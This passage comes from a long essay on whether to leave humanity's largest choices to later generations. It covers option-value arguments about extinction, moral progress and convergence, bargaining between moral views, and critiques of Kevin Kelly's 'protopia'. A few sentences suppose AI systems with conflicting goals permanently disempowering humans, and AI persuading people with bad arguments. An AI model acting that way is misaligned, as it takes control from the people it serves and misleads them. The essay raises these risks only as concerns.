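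Rozendal accepts that humanity's future value is very uncertain, and that extinction is irreversible in the relevant sense. (Another intelligent species might evolve while the Earth remains habitable, but nobody could choose to bring that about.) The argument still lacks a reason to think that descendants will use the option. They would need both the desire and the ability to change course, and the ability takes coordination as well as technology. Bostrom hopes for a future humanity with great powers and a tendency to use them wisely. Survival is necessary for that, but it doesn't guarantee the wisdom. Rozendal argues that if descendants had both the ability and the motivation, the future would probably be going well already.

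Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz had made this point in 2018, in an article that on the whole defends efforts to prevent extinction. Oswald-Drummond quotes their reasoning in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*. People who would give up settling space for moral reasons must have fairly good values and be fairly unselfish, so they would probably have settled it fairly decently. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones, and those agents won't refrain from settling space.

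An example with invented numbers shows how little the option may then be worth. Suppose that settling space would be harmful, with a harm of 2 if careful, altruistic people do it and 40 if careless people or machines do it. Each group is equally likely to end up in charge. Without any option to refrain, the expected harm is 21. With the option, the careful group stays at home and the careless group goes anyway, so the expected harm is 20, a reduction of less than 5 per cent.

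The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom Oswald-Drummond also quotes, describes how a civilisation could come to this without anyone planning it. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return by accident and compassionate people lose control, and far less to come from people who reflect for years and then act on their conclusions. A policy of ensuring survival and leaving the ethics for later therefore helps to prevent suffering only in the second kind of case, where help is needed least.

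In a guide to reducing s-risks (risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far), Anthony DiGiovanni names two ways to lose control. Settlers might leave for distant parts of space before humanity has reflected enough, and the distances could then make it very hard for their civilisations to coordinate. Or AI agents might permanently disempower humans and cause such suffering themselves. Oswald-Drummond's own, more general reason is that the inhabitants of a terrible world are unlikely to be able to stop, think and agree on a way out, because if they could, their world would probably not have become so terrible.

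These critics mostly worry that the wrong people or machines will decide. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, also worries about careful decision-makers. In a comment under Oswald-Drummond's post, he argues that thoughtful people might accept enormous risks of suffering for enormous benefits, endorse harsh retribution, or care more about free will than about preventing harm. He thinks the case for options is strongest when he will hold them himself, and even then he might become selfish or corrupt. Humanity as a whole, he writes, is "a very different agent from myself". A long period of reflection would not reassure him if those reflecting disagreed with him from the start. He compares them to machines bent on filling the universe with paperclips that pause to consider whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

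Magnus Vinding, another commenter, notes that option value comes with option disvalue, since a civilisation that keeps its options open could also lose control and cause a worst-case future. In the valley formula, 10g is the official's gain from the option and 15(1 − b) is the loss. Rozendal raises the opposite concern that, if a small group of altruists could one day end a hopeless civilisation, a small group of fanatics could end one with excellent prospects.

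### Reasons to leave the choice to them anyway

Gloor rejects only what he calls the naive version of the argument, and he lists several reasons why survival has some option value even for people who give priority to preventing suffering. Some risk of suffering will remain after long, careful reflection, so people who choose carefully would still have something to prevent. Later discoveries might also change which dangers look greatest, for example by showing that failing to act causes more harm than people now assume. If many people come to believe, after long reflection, that creating good things matters a great deal, this may be evidence that the future holds more of those things than it now seems to.

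He concludes that option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". It does not make prevention the top priority for someone who gives only a small probability, say 1 to 20 per cent, to views on which good futures can make up for bad ones. As that probability grows, the option becomes highly relevant. The disagreement with Bostrom and MacAskill is therefore partly one of degree. It depends on how the probability of a good future compares with the amount of suffering in a bad one, which nobody can estimate well.

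Later knowledge also matters a good deal in the valley. Leaving the decision to the successor, who is right only 65 per cent of the time, is still better than a permanent ban, because the successor will have read the news before deciding, while the ban would stay in place whatever the news was.

The formula also counts every disagreement as the successor's mistake. Suppose the successor departs from the official's wishes half the time, whatever the news. The official would value the option at −2.5. But if the official is the one in error in half of those disagreements, and the two are right whenever they agree, the successor is right 75 per cent of the time and the option is worth 3.75. Tomasik would answer that he and most people disagree about what matters, so their greater knowledge wouldn't change their minds. That may be true, but the young Russian was equally sure of his ideals. How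 much to trust later people's judgement in such disputes depends on whether moral judgement tends to improve over time.

One defence is that later people may have a right to decide how they live even if they decide badly, just as voters have a right to elect a poor government. Thomas Jefferson made a strong version of this argument to James Madison in 1789, claiming that the earth belongs to the living and that laws should lapse after nineteen years. Beck's objection to the young Russian appeals to something similar. On this view, the official should leave the valley to the next generation because it will be theirs, regardless of q or the expected return.

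This is a good reason not to restrict the choices of people who are going to exist. It is a weaker reason to ensure that they exist, since if humanity dies out, no later people will have been denied their say. The right also has limits, particularly for space settlement. Voters who choose a poor government mostly harm themselves and can vote it out, but people who decided to settle other star systems would be choosing for every generation after them, and perhaps for animals or sentient machines that had no vote. If later people have a right to decide, so do the people who come after them, so the claim counts against irreversible settlement as well as against a permanent ban.

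None of this leads the critics to favour extinction. Oswald-Drummond writes that the lesson is to put some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, not to raise the risk of extinction. One reader complained that the post's title might mislead people into thinking that efforts to preserve options never work, when the post criticised only one argument about extinction. The negative option value in the valley also does not carry over simply to humanity, because a ban on building leaves the valley and its people as they were, whereas extinction would also end everything else that anyone values.

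Instead of imposing a ban, the official can try to improve the successor. Raising the eager successor's reliability in bad cases from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the value of the option from −0.5 to 4. In the space example, the option to refrain removed 1 unit of expected harm, but halving the harm that careless settlers do would remove 10. Gloor argues that this kind of work is worthwhile on a wider range of moral views than preventing extinction alone. He includes AI policy and research on making AI systems share human aims. People who expect a wonderful future and people who fear one full of suffering both have reason to want better decision-makers in charge of it.

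## Whether later generations will judge better

A right to decide does not depend on deciding well. But most people who want to leave the largest questions to later generations also expect those generations to answer them better. That expectation combines five claims about the people who will choose:

1. They will know more facts.
2. They will reason better from the facts they know.
3. They will have better motives.
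4. They will have the power to act on their judgement.
5. They will be answering the question that people ask today.

The safest assumption is that later generations will know more, but they could know more while the other four claims are false. Suppose a council decides in 2080 whether to develop the valley, with fifty more years of flood records than today's official has. The councillors may misread the records because their party has always favoured building. They may read them correctly and approve the scheme because they own shares in it. They may want to refuse, but an old contract obliges them to build. Or they may ask only which scheme would earn the most, when the official wanted to know whether a town there would be a good place to live.

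If each of the five claims had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, all five would be true only 59 per cent of the time. That is just below the reliability at which leaving the valley to a successor stopped being worth anything. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem, because people who reason well may also notice their own bad motives, and a council can reach the right decision by luck, but better records still improve only one of the five chances.

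### The abolition of slavery

Three hundred years ago slavery was legal in much of the world, and today no state recognises a right to own another person. Almost everyone regards this as moral progress. New knowledge explains only part of the change. Abolitionists publicised conditions on slave ships that many of their readers had not known about, but slave owners knew more about slavery than those readers and mostly went on defending it.

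The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that liberalism is objectively correct and humanity is gradually discovering this. He thinks this is the best explanation for his evidence, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Testing Moral Progress*. Attitudes have moved in a liberal direction on war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonisation, and Huemer finds it hard to name an issue on which they have moved the other way. On his account, abolition was an improvement because slavery had always been wrong.

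The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), focus on inclusivity, which means extending moral standing to people outside one's own group and to some animals. They reject the idea that evolution made people permanently tribal. Their theory, first set out in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), is that people become more hostile to outsiders if they grow up among signs that outsiders are dangerous. The signs they list are physical insecurity, a high risk of parasites, severe competition between groups for resources, and a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation. They call inclusive morality "a luxury good" because it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome such conditions.

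On this account, abolition was an improvement because it gave moral standing to people whom others had wrongly excluded. The theory explains when such a change can happen, but evolutionary history can't establish that the exclusion was wrong. That takes a moral argument, such as the abolitionists' argument that Africans had the same standing as anyone else.

Philip Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) does not rely on moral facts that exist before anyone discovers them. Kitcher understands progress as solving problems, so a society can move away from a bad situation without approaching any final goal. The problem with slavery was that nobody in power had to listen to enslaved people's complaints. For Kitcher, a change is justified if it would survive an ideal conversation among everyone affected, using the best available information and looking for an outcome they can all live with. Real changes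 of this kind came slowly and partly by luck, so he wants institutions that deliberately seek out unheard complaints.

These accounts give different reasons to trust later generations. If Huemer is right, they will have had longer to discover the truth. Buchanan and Powell's answer would depend on whether those generations live in safety, and Kitcher's on whether their institutions listen to complaints. Listening may not be enough, however. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that much past progress happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves. People slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't campaign. Designers could also create digital minds that never complain about their servitude.

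### Other explanations of the trend

People learned their values from the history they are judging, so that history would tend to look like movement toward those values even if it had no direction. Suppose a society's values move one step left or right each generation, with equal probability. After 100 generations, its members measure how far each earlier generation was from their own position. The average squared distance for generation t is 100 − t, which is 100 at the start, 50 halfway through and 1 for their parents. On average, earlier generations appear to move steadily toward their values, yet the next step is as likely to go left as right.

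Huemer's evidence is stronger than this. He claims that separate societies have converged, whereas societies that each tossed their own coin would drift apart. But MacAskill and Moorhouse offer three explanations of convergence that involve no moral discovery. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that depended on who industrialised first and who won the Second World War. Industrial societies may favour these values because liberal societies do better economically. Or countries may conform to gain trade and avoid war, as when many abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. None of these causes would guarantee further progress, and an economic cause might stop working after AGI, when human labour may no longer have economic value.

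It is uncertain whether moral views are converging. Slavery became more common as farming and early states spread, so attitudes have moved in both directions over the past ten thousand years. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), used surveys from 1981 to 2022 and found that countries' values had moved apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression. The amount of progress also depends on the values used to measure it. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, could object that the United States would have over a billion people if women had kept having at least four children on average, as they did until the late nineteenth century. Anyone who cares about animals could point to factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

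A speaker in *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex, argues that wealth is the main source of a society's power and is therefore more likely to shape its values than to result from them. Huemer had already considered a gene that might make people illiberal in poor societies and liberal in rich ones. He saw no advantage in such a gene and no time for it to evolve, since nearly all people have lived in poor societies. Buchanan and Powell describe a similar trait, which partly answers his objection. Strangers were dangerous at some times and useful at others, so people who could adjust accordingly may have done better, even if no one was rich. This remains a hypothesis about the distant past. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, also concludes that the historical evidence fits antirealism better, the view that no moral facts exist independently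 of what people think.

Even if values improved in the past, they may not keep improving. Writing about what he calls cultural drift, Hanson argues that many small cultures used to compete, and that war, famine and disease eliminated those with harmful customs. Now a few very large cultures change quickly, with little pressure to correct their mistakes. He treats low birth rates as the main symptom, and expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to outgrow everyone else. He judges cultures by whether they survive. A slave-owning empire could meet that standard, so drifting away from it is not necessarily moral decline. But if he is right about how values spread, the people who decide later may be the descendants of those who had the most children, regardless of what anyone concluded by reflection.

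MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more hopeful kind of selection. Altruists who care about the distant future may save more than other people. If they start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and their share grows by 2 per cent a year relative to everyone else's, they will own half of it after about 230 years. However, a patient dynasty or a fanatical sect could do the same, and other people might make the irreversible decisions before then.

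Moral gains can also be lost. Buchanan and Powell argue that inclusive morality may erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people come to believe that they have. A politician could therefore reverse it just by persuading people that outsiders threaten them. Attitudes have become more inclusive in important respects, but Buchanan and Powell consider this path neither inevitable nor perhaps even probable.

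### What "better" means under different views of ethics

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, whatever anyone thinks. He often writes as a realist, but says that antirealists can usually replace the correct moral view with what they would prefer after an ideal process of reflection. This substitution matters more for the claim that later generations will judge better, because the claim then concerns a particular person's reflection.

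If moral realism is true, later people can know more about ethics for the same reason that they can know more about physics. They may still not act on what they learn. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a true morality would strike most people as strange, even alien. Philosophers disagree about whether believing an act to be wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to find out what is wrong, as when they avoid being lectured about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may accept that they ought to give but still keep their money.

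If "better" instead means only "closer to what I prefer now", later generations could still find better ways to achieve present aims, because they will know more facts, but any change in their ultimate aims would count as a loss. Someone with this view has the same reason to restrict later generations as the young Russian had to restrict his older self, and might even welcome the lock-in of present values.

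The view that appeals to idealised reflection gives more reason to wait, since a person's present values may differ from those they would hold after thinking carefully. But two people who start from different intuitions can reflect without making mistakes and still reach very different values. They also have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give simplicity and how far they are willing to move from their initial intuitions. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that claiming one way of reflecting is objectively correct fits badly with the doubts about objective morality that made this antirealist view attractive. On this view, waiting helps someone only if later people reflect in roughly the way that person would have wanted.

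### Whether people would converge after AGI

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. Their standard is demanding because they want to know whether society would reach a "mostly-great" future, worth at least half as much as a best feasible one, and they argued in an earlier essay that few futures qualify. People would also need to care about whatever is best, even if it differed from what they now value. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would not change course on learning that something else was better, lacks this motive.

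Present agreement is weak evidence that people's moral views would converge. People agree about health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any aim. As technology makes them abundant, differences in people's aims will matter more. One person might then seek a state of undifferentiated bliss, while another wants a life in which strong preferences are satisfied. Some agreement also results from pressure. For example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after federal pressure to end the practice. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more.

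AI could let each person run billions of simulated processes of reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would remove many factual errors and bad inferences, but they doubt that it would produce agreement. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and people could choose AI advisers in the same way. People might also refuse to act on the results. For example, few would cancel their partner's birthday present, even if they suspected that after countless years of reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger.

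Very rich people might become more altruistic once they have satisfied their selfish wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this argument seriously but find little support for it so far. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Some selfish wants may also have no limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

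Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. A contributor to the online discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* is more hopeful, because human brains are very similar and moralities have already converged a good deal under modern conditions. The contributor also argues that people can negotiate, and that their selfish wants mostly concern their own lives, which leaves most of the universe free for other purposes. These are better reasons to expect a tolerable settlement than agreement on the precise details that MacAskill and Moorhouse think a mostly-great future requires.

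### Trade between moral views

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore put more hope in partial agreement followed by trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, while a few total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups can also share resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings who have both.

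Trade is less useful when both sides value every additional galaxy as much as the last and want to use it in their own way. People with such values may be rare today, but great wealth and AI-assisted reflection could make them common. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists are about ten times as common in this group as in the whole population, so if 1 per cent of everyone were altruistic, about 10 per cent of this group would be. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. For example, two people who care about worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the possibility of a bargain between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who want it to become radically different.

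The bargaining power that makes trade possible also allows threats. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a person who cares about animals hands over resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, threats carried out with even a small fraction of all resources could destroy most of the future's value. A majority could also ban things that only a minority values. If only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right moral view.

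MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. On this analysis, anyone who leaves the choice to later generations should care about the rules those generations will bargain under, as well as how wise they will be.

### Disagreement about which arguments are better

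In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects that people will have to extend their concepts and practices to a world very different from today's, and will probably want AI to help. Dai, who objected that people disagree about which arguments are better, thinks such help could make matters worse. He pictures a philosophical debate as a tree of arguments, objections and replies that grows exponentially. Philosophers who have read the same part of the tree still reach different conclusions, and nobody knows how much of it they must explore before they can trust an answer. AI systems could extend the tree much faster, but they might choose unpromising branches or write more than any human could read. People might then let the AI systems draw the conclusions, especially if rapid technological change kept raising urgent questions.

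In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares philosophy with the deformed hands that early image generators produced. Developers could tell whether they were fixing the hands because anyone can see a sixth finger, but philosophers have no such check. He worries that AI systems will learn to persuade people with bad arguments, and that some people will lock in their current religion or ideology to show their loyalty. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, he warns that even AI systems with good intentions might give people power so quickly that people's moral development could not keep up. Dai also thinks that people often adopt moral views to gain status, and that few will admit it because doing so would lower their status.

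One reader replied that people would notice if an AI were bad at philosophy and would not give it power, just as they would not employ it as a mathematician if it were bad at mathematics. This argument works only if people can tell good philosophy from bad, and the reader admitted that they might not be able to.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 per cent. He argues that people already know things nobody can verify, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false signs of age, and that AI might copy whatever ability makes this possible. People can also often recognise better philosophy than they can write, so human philosophers could grade the reasoning of a first generation of AI systems, and each generation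 could then grade the next.

Bentham's Bulldog finds a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would train AI systems to reason by different rules, test them on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask the most accurate ones the moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that good reasoning about forecasts might not carry over to ethics, where the answer could depend on having the right intuitions. Repeated grading might also produce a brilliant Kantian system and a brilliant utilitarian one that still disagree.

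Neither plan would make people act on a right answer. A commenter on Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* predicts that the people in charge would refuse a finished theory of ethics if offered one. Dai shares the worry, but he doubts that spreading power would help, because he thinks the average person is less interested in such questions than the head of a typical AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse's reason for spreading power is that if more people take part in the bargaining, at least one of them is more likely to have the right view and something to trade for it. This does not require ordinary people to be good philosophers.

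## Whether small improvements add up to progress

Protopia needs an improvement of only one or two per cent a year, because small gains compound. Something that grows by 1 per cent a year is 2.7 times as large after a century (1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70), and at 2 per cent it is 7.2 times as large. If that holds for the world as a whole, people can make great progress without agreeing on an ideal society. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a single quantity, and Kelly never specifies which one.

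### What grows by one per cent

Kelly describes the improvement in two inconsistent ways. He says the world should be one or two per cent better than last year, but also that there will be progress if people create "only 1% more than we destroy each year". Suppose a society has 1,000 units of good things and destroys 50 of them in a year. If it creates 1 per cent more than it destroys, it creates 50.5 units, and its stock grows by 0.05 per cent. After a century at that rate, the stock would be 5 per cent larger, whereas growth of 1 per cent a year would make it 170 per cent larger.

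Kelly separately divides the world into 51 per cent good and 49 per cent bad. If the good share grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach 100 per cent after 68 years, but Kelly thinks a world without problems is impossible. Suppose instead that the amounts of good and bad both grow by 1 per cent a year, which fits his view that inventions bring new problems. After a century, 51 units of good become 137.9 and 49 units of bad become 132.5, so the surplus rises from 2 to 5.4. But someone who gives the bad a tenth more weight would see a deficit grow from 2.9 to 7.8, because compounding enlarges the initial balance whether it is good or bad.

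In an interview that Haldar quotes in *Technium*, Kelly says that new possibilities tip the balance between the problems a technology solves and those it creates. Progress would then mean more choice, but there is no neutral way to measure choice either.

### Two goods on one scale

Suppose people in a river basin care about two things, the goods they can buy and the wild salmon in the river. Each year the goods increase by 3 per cent and the salmon decline by 2 per cent. Someone who gives the two equal weight sees a first-year gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 per cent. Someone who gives goods a weight of 0.3 and salmon a weight of 0.7 sees a loss of 0.5 per cent. They agree on all the facts, so better statistics won't settle their disagreement.

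After a century A is 19 times larger and B has lost 87 per cent. The verdict now also depends on how people combine the two goods:

| Weights of A and B | First year | After a century, if they add | After a century, if they multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | +0.5% | 9.7 times the start | 1.6 times the start |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | −0.5% | 5.9 times the start | 0.59 times the start |

Adding the goods with fixed weights assumes that purchases can replace the last salmon as easily as the first. On that assumption, even the person who cares mostly about salmon sees an overall gain from the nineteenth year onwards. Multiplying the goods instead, each raised to the power of its weight, makes further losses of salmon matter more as salmon become scarce. In 2010 the United Nations switched its Human Development Index from adding to multiplying so that a high income could no longer fully make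 up for poor health or schooling.

The example's growth rates are realistic. The Living Planet Index, in which the conservation organisation WWF averages changes in thousands of monitored animal populations, fell by 73 per cent between 1970 and 2020. That is about 2.6 per cent a year, while world output grew by about 3 per cent a year. (The index averages rates of change, so it doesn't mean that 73 per cent of wild animals disappeared.)

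Somebody has to set the weights, and in a market buyers do so in proportion to what they can spend. In a talk for Big Think, Kelly praises the Amish for choosing technologies together, by asking whether each one will keep their communities close. They have slowly accepted mobile phones because phones help keep their scattered settlements close. But a community can choose this way only about things it is able to refuse, and it can't refuse a dam that somebody else builds upstream.

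Later generations will probably give the salmon less weight because they won't remember a full river. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this as a "shifting baseline," in which each generation of scientists took the fish stocks of its own youth as normal. This is a problem for Kelly, who wants people to judge progress by looking back and comparing new harms with old ones.

It also matters whether the salmon can come back. If they could recover by 3 per cent a year, the river would be full again in about seven decades. But if too few are left to breed, no later growth in A will restore them. An average growth rate doesn't show whether a loss is permanent, and the risk of permanent loss is also the reason for waiting before building in the valley.

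### Uphill steps to a low summit

Even people who agree on how to measure progress can miss a better outcome by making only small improvements. In computer science, "hill climbing" is a method that repeatedly makes whichever small change helps most and stops when none does. A walker who follows this method will stop at the top of a foothill if every path to the mountain first goes down. Similarly, a city where most people drive may keep widening roads because each widening saves drivers a little time. Thirty years later, no further widening helps, and most commuters would rather have a railway. But building one would mean ten years of higher taxes and closed streets, so a city that takes only steps that pay off within a year will never build it.

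How often small improvements add up to progress depends on whether people can improve the parts of a society separately. Suppose a society has ten institutions, each with two possible forms, which gives 1,024 arrangements. If each institution does good or harm regardless of the others, reformers who fix them one at a time will reach the best arrangement. The biologist Stuart Kauffman studied the opposite case, in which changing one part can alter the value of everything else at random. Each arrangement then has a one in eleven chance of being better than all ten arrangements that differ from it in one institution. On average there are 93 such peaks, where no single change is an improvement, and only one of them is the best arrangement overall. Real societies lie between these cases, and Popper's method of changing one institution at a time works best in those near the first.

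Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people don't need to know about Everest to tell which of two other mountains is higher. Such a comparison is enough to choose between two reforms. But the philosopher A. John Simmons replied that someone who wants to reach the highest peak can't just climb whichever slope is nearest. MacAskill's lost travellers climb in order to look around, so they could accept a descent afterwards, but Kelly's protopians have no reason to descend unless they are willing to let things get worse for several years.

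A series of improvements can also pass a point of no return. Off Newfoundland, larger and better-equipped ships raised the catch of northern cod to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock then collapsed, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992. It reopened commercial fishing in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. Kelly worries about asteroids and nuclear war interrupting the compounding, but in this case the growth in fishing caused the collapse.

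### Critics of a stronger belief

Much of the best-known criticism of progress concerns a stronger belief than Kelly's. In *The Tree of Knowledge and Other Essays*, the Finnish philosopher von Wright (1993) traces that belief from Fontenelle, who wrote in 1688 that human wisdom would grow without end, to Condorcet, who also expected moral and political perfection. Herbert Spencer later called progress a "benevolent necessity". Von Wright answers that evolution makes species better at surviving, but not necessarily better in any other way. This argument does not affect protopia, since Kelly does not believe in a final destination or in a law that guarantees improvement.

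Von Wright holds that "progress", unlike "growth" or "change", is a value word, and that the only measure of it is how people value their own situation, so rising literacy or income can't prove that life has improved. His example is a town centre full of offices and banks, which works well for officials and large companies. As rents rise, small shops close and residents move to the outskirts, and those who work in town spend hours travelling. Measured output could rise throughout. Kelly's claim that protopia "runs on facts" is therefore too simple, although facts about what people value are still evidence.

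Von Wright also rejects theories of inevitable decline, and he wants people to treat progress as a task and keep working at it. According to Saari, in *Tiede ja teknologia valinneet liittolaisekseen rajattoman kasvun*, Finnish critics complained that his pessimism was paralysing, but even if it was, that would not make him wrong.

The political philosopher John Gray (2004) argues in *An illusion with a future* that science accumulates, but ethics and politics are practical skills that each generation has to learn again and can easily lose. For example, the United States ratified the UN convention against torture in 1994 and was waterboarding prisoners less than ten years later. Gray accepts that there are universal goods and that some periods are better than others, but he denies that the gains last or that the goods are compatible, since justice conflicts with mercy and personal freedom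 with social cohesion. He also criticizes piecemeal social engineers because he thinks they still want to remake the world, only more slowly.

That last charge does not fit Kelly, who does not aim to remake the world. The claim that gains don't last is more serious, because gains compound only if earlier ones are kept. Improving by 1 per cent a year brings a gain of 35 per cent over thirty years, but a single setback of 26 per cent in that time would erase it. If Gray is right about politics, setbacks of about that size are normal. But he contrasts politics with science too sharply, because constitutions, courts and schools also store what earlier generations learned. They do so less reliably than scientific journals, and historians would have to judge how much less.

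### People whom the total leaves out

Walter Benjamin, a German Jewish critic, wrote *On the Concept of History* (Benjamin, 1940) in exile in France, in the year he died fleeing the Nazis. He blames the collapse of the German workers' movement partly on its belief that it was swimming with the tide. This is an objection to the idea that progress is inevitable, but his main argument concerns people whom no later gain can help. He imagines an angel facing the past, who sees one catastrophe where other people see a chain of events. The angel would like to stay and wake the dead, but a storm, which people call progress, drives it backwards into the future.

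Kelly writes that increasing returns can, in the long term, make up for even the most terrible wars. A total can recover this way without bringing back the people who died. An average of the living can even rise because somebody dies. If nine people have a welfare of 50 each and one has 10, their average is 46. If the worst-off person dies, the average rises by almost 9 per cent, to 50. Benjamin objects to treating time as empty and uniform, to be filled with facts one after another. The formula for compounding treats time this way, since each year is one more multiplication.

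This criticism applies less to Popper, who rejected making living people suffer for a distant goal. Benjamin gives no rule for deciding which losses should stop a project, and almost every railway and new surgical operation has killed someone. A protopian could record such losses separately instead of subtracting them from the gains, but then a net improvement of 1 per cent would no longer be enough to call a year good.

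Victims may also be told that they are behind. In *The End of Progress* (2016), the philosopher Amy Allen distinguishes progress as a fact about the past from progress as an aim for the future. She criticises Jürgen Habermas and other critical theorists for defending their political principles partly by claiming that modern Europe resulted from a process of learning. European empires made similar claims about themselves. For example, John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism over "barbarians" was legitimate if it improved them. Allen thinks people need not rank whole societies on one path to work for a better society, or to call a particular change an improvement by standards they hold with some humility.

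Kelly could accept most of this. He recommends an aim, which he could do even if the past had been a steady decline. But he also relies on the past to show that one or two per cent a year is achievable, so he needs at least some facts about what improved and for whom.

### The measured record

Kelly says that improvement shows up in every measurement of health, safety, literacy and rights, but gives no figures. The psychologist Steven Pinker in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and the physician Hans Rosling in *Factfulness* (2018) give many. Later estimates from United Nations agencies and the website Our World in Data mostly support them:

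| Measure | Then | Recently |
|---|---|---|
| Children who die before the age of five | about 43% (1800) | 3.7% (2023) |
| Life expectancy at birth | about 32 years (1900) | 73 years (2023) |
| Adults who can read and write | about 12% (1820) | about 87% (2023) |
| Deaths in natural disasters | about 500,000 a year (1920s) | about 50,000 a year (2010s) |

The oldest figures are rough, but the changes are far too large for errors to explain. When asked what progress means, Pinker replies that nearly everyone prefers life to death, health to sickness, and knowledge to ignorance. This is a good answer to the problem of weights, because if every good on a list increases, any set of positive weights shows a gain. But it works only for goods on the list, which doesn't include the salmon.

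Rosling answered people who thought talk of improvement belittled suffering. He compared the world to a premature baby in an incubator, whose condition may be improving every day and still be critical. Pinker also says progress is not inevitable, and recent data support this. The UN estimates that life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, before it recovered. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946, although wars killed a much larger share of humanity in the late 1940s. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, found that by 2024 the level of democracy for the average person had fallen to that of 1985. Gains in health have so far lasted better than gains in peace and political freedom, roughly as Gray would expect.

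Child mortality has fallen by an average of about 1.1 per cent a year since 1800, very close to Kelly's rate. But child mortality can't go below zero, and literacy can't exceed 100 per cent. If life expectancy grew by 1 per cent a year for another century, it would reach almost 200 years. The measures that best support the claim of past progress are therefore nearing their limits, at least without a radical change in human biology. Income and the number of choices are the obvious quantities that could keep compounding.

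### Wants that grow too

The historian Christopher Lasch's objection to progress in *The True and Only Heaven* (1991) applies to this kind of growth. He defines progress as "steady improvement with no foreseeable ending at all" (quoted in Christianity Today's *getting better all time*), which is very close to protopia. He argues that since Adam Smith, liberals have assumed that human wants are insatiable, so production must expand forever to satisfy them. Earlier moralists had condemned insatiable desire as a cause of unhappiness, but liberals came to see it as a "powerful stimulus to economic development" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *The Economy of Desire and the Failure of Politics*, 2011).

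If people's wants and their means to satisfy them both grow by 1 per cent a year, after a century they will own 2.7 times as much but be no closer to having enough. Lasch preferred what he called moral realism, the understanding that getting anything means giving something up. He found it among small farmers, shopkeepers and artisans. *A Modern Jeremiad*, in First Things, quotes him as saying that they were "more often victims of 'improvement' than beneficiaries".

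Lasch is more convincing about consumer goods than about the figures in the table. Parents who want their children to survive want something definite, and a vaccine can provide it without creating a larger want of the same kind. Susan McWilliams, a political scientist who admires Lasch, also describes a gap in his alternative. In *The True and Only Lasch* (Modern Age, 2016), she notes that he himself admitted the populist writers he valued called for small-scale production without explaining how a modern economy could achieve it. Still, a protopian who counts every new product as a gain has no answer to Lasch. To answer him, Kelly would have to show that next year's choices satisfy wants people already have, or that the new wants are worth having.

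### Progress as learning

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi defends progress without relying on any quantity that grows. In *Critique of Forms of Life* (2014) and *Progress and Regression* (2023), she treats institutions such as the family or the market as attempts to solve problems. These institutions run into difficulties, often caused by earlier solutions. In her view, a change is progress if people deal with those difficulties by taking account of what went wrong before, and remain able to go on learning. They don't need to know where the process will end, or whether it will. Regression, in her sense, happens when people can no longer learn from what goes wrong, as when a government responds to unemployment by blaming foreigners.

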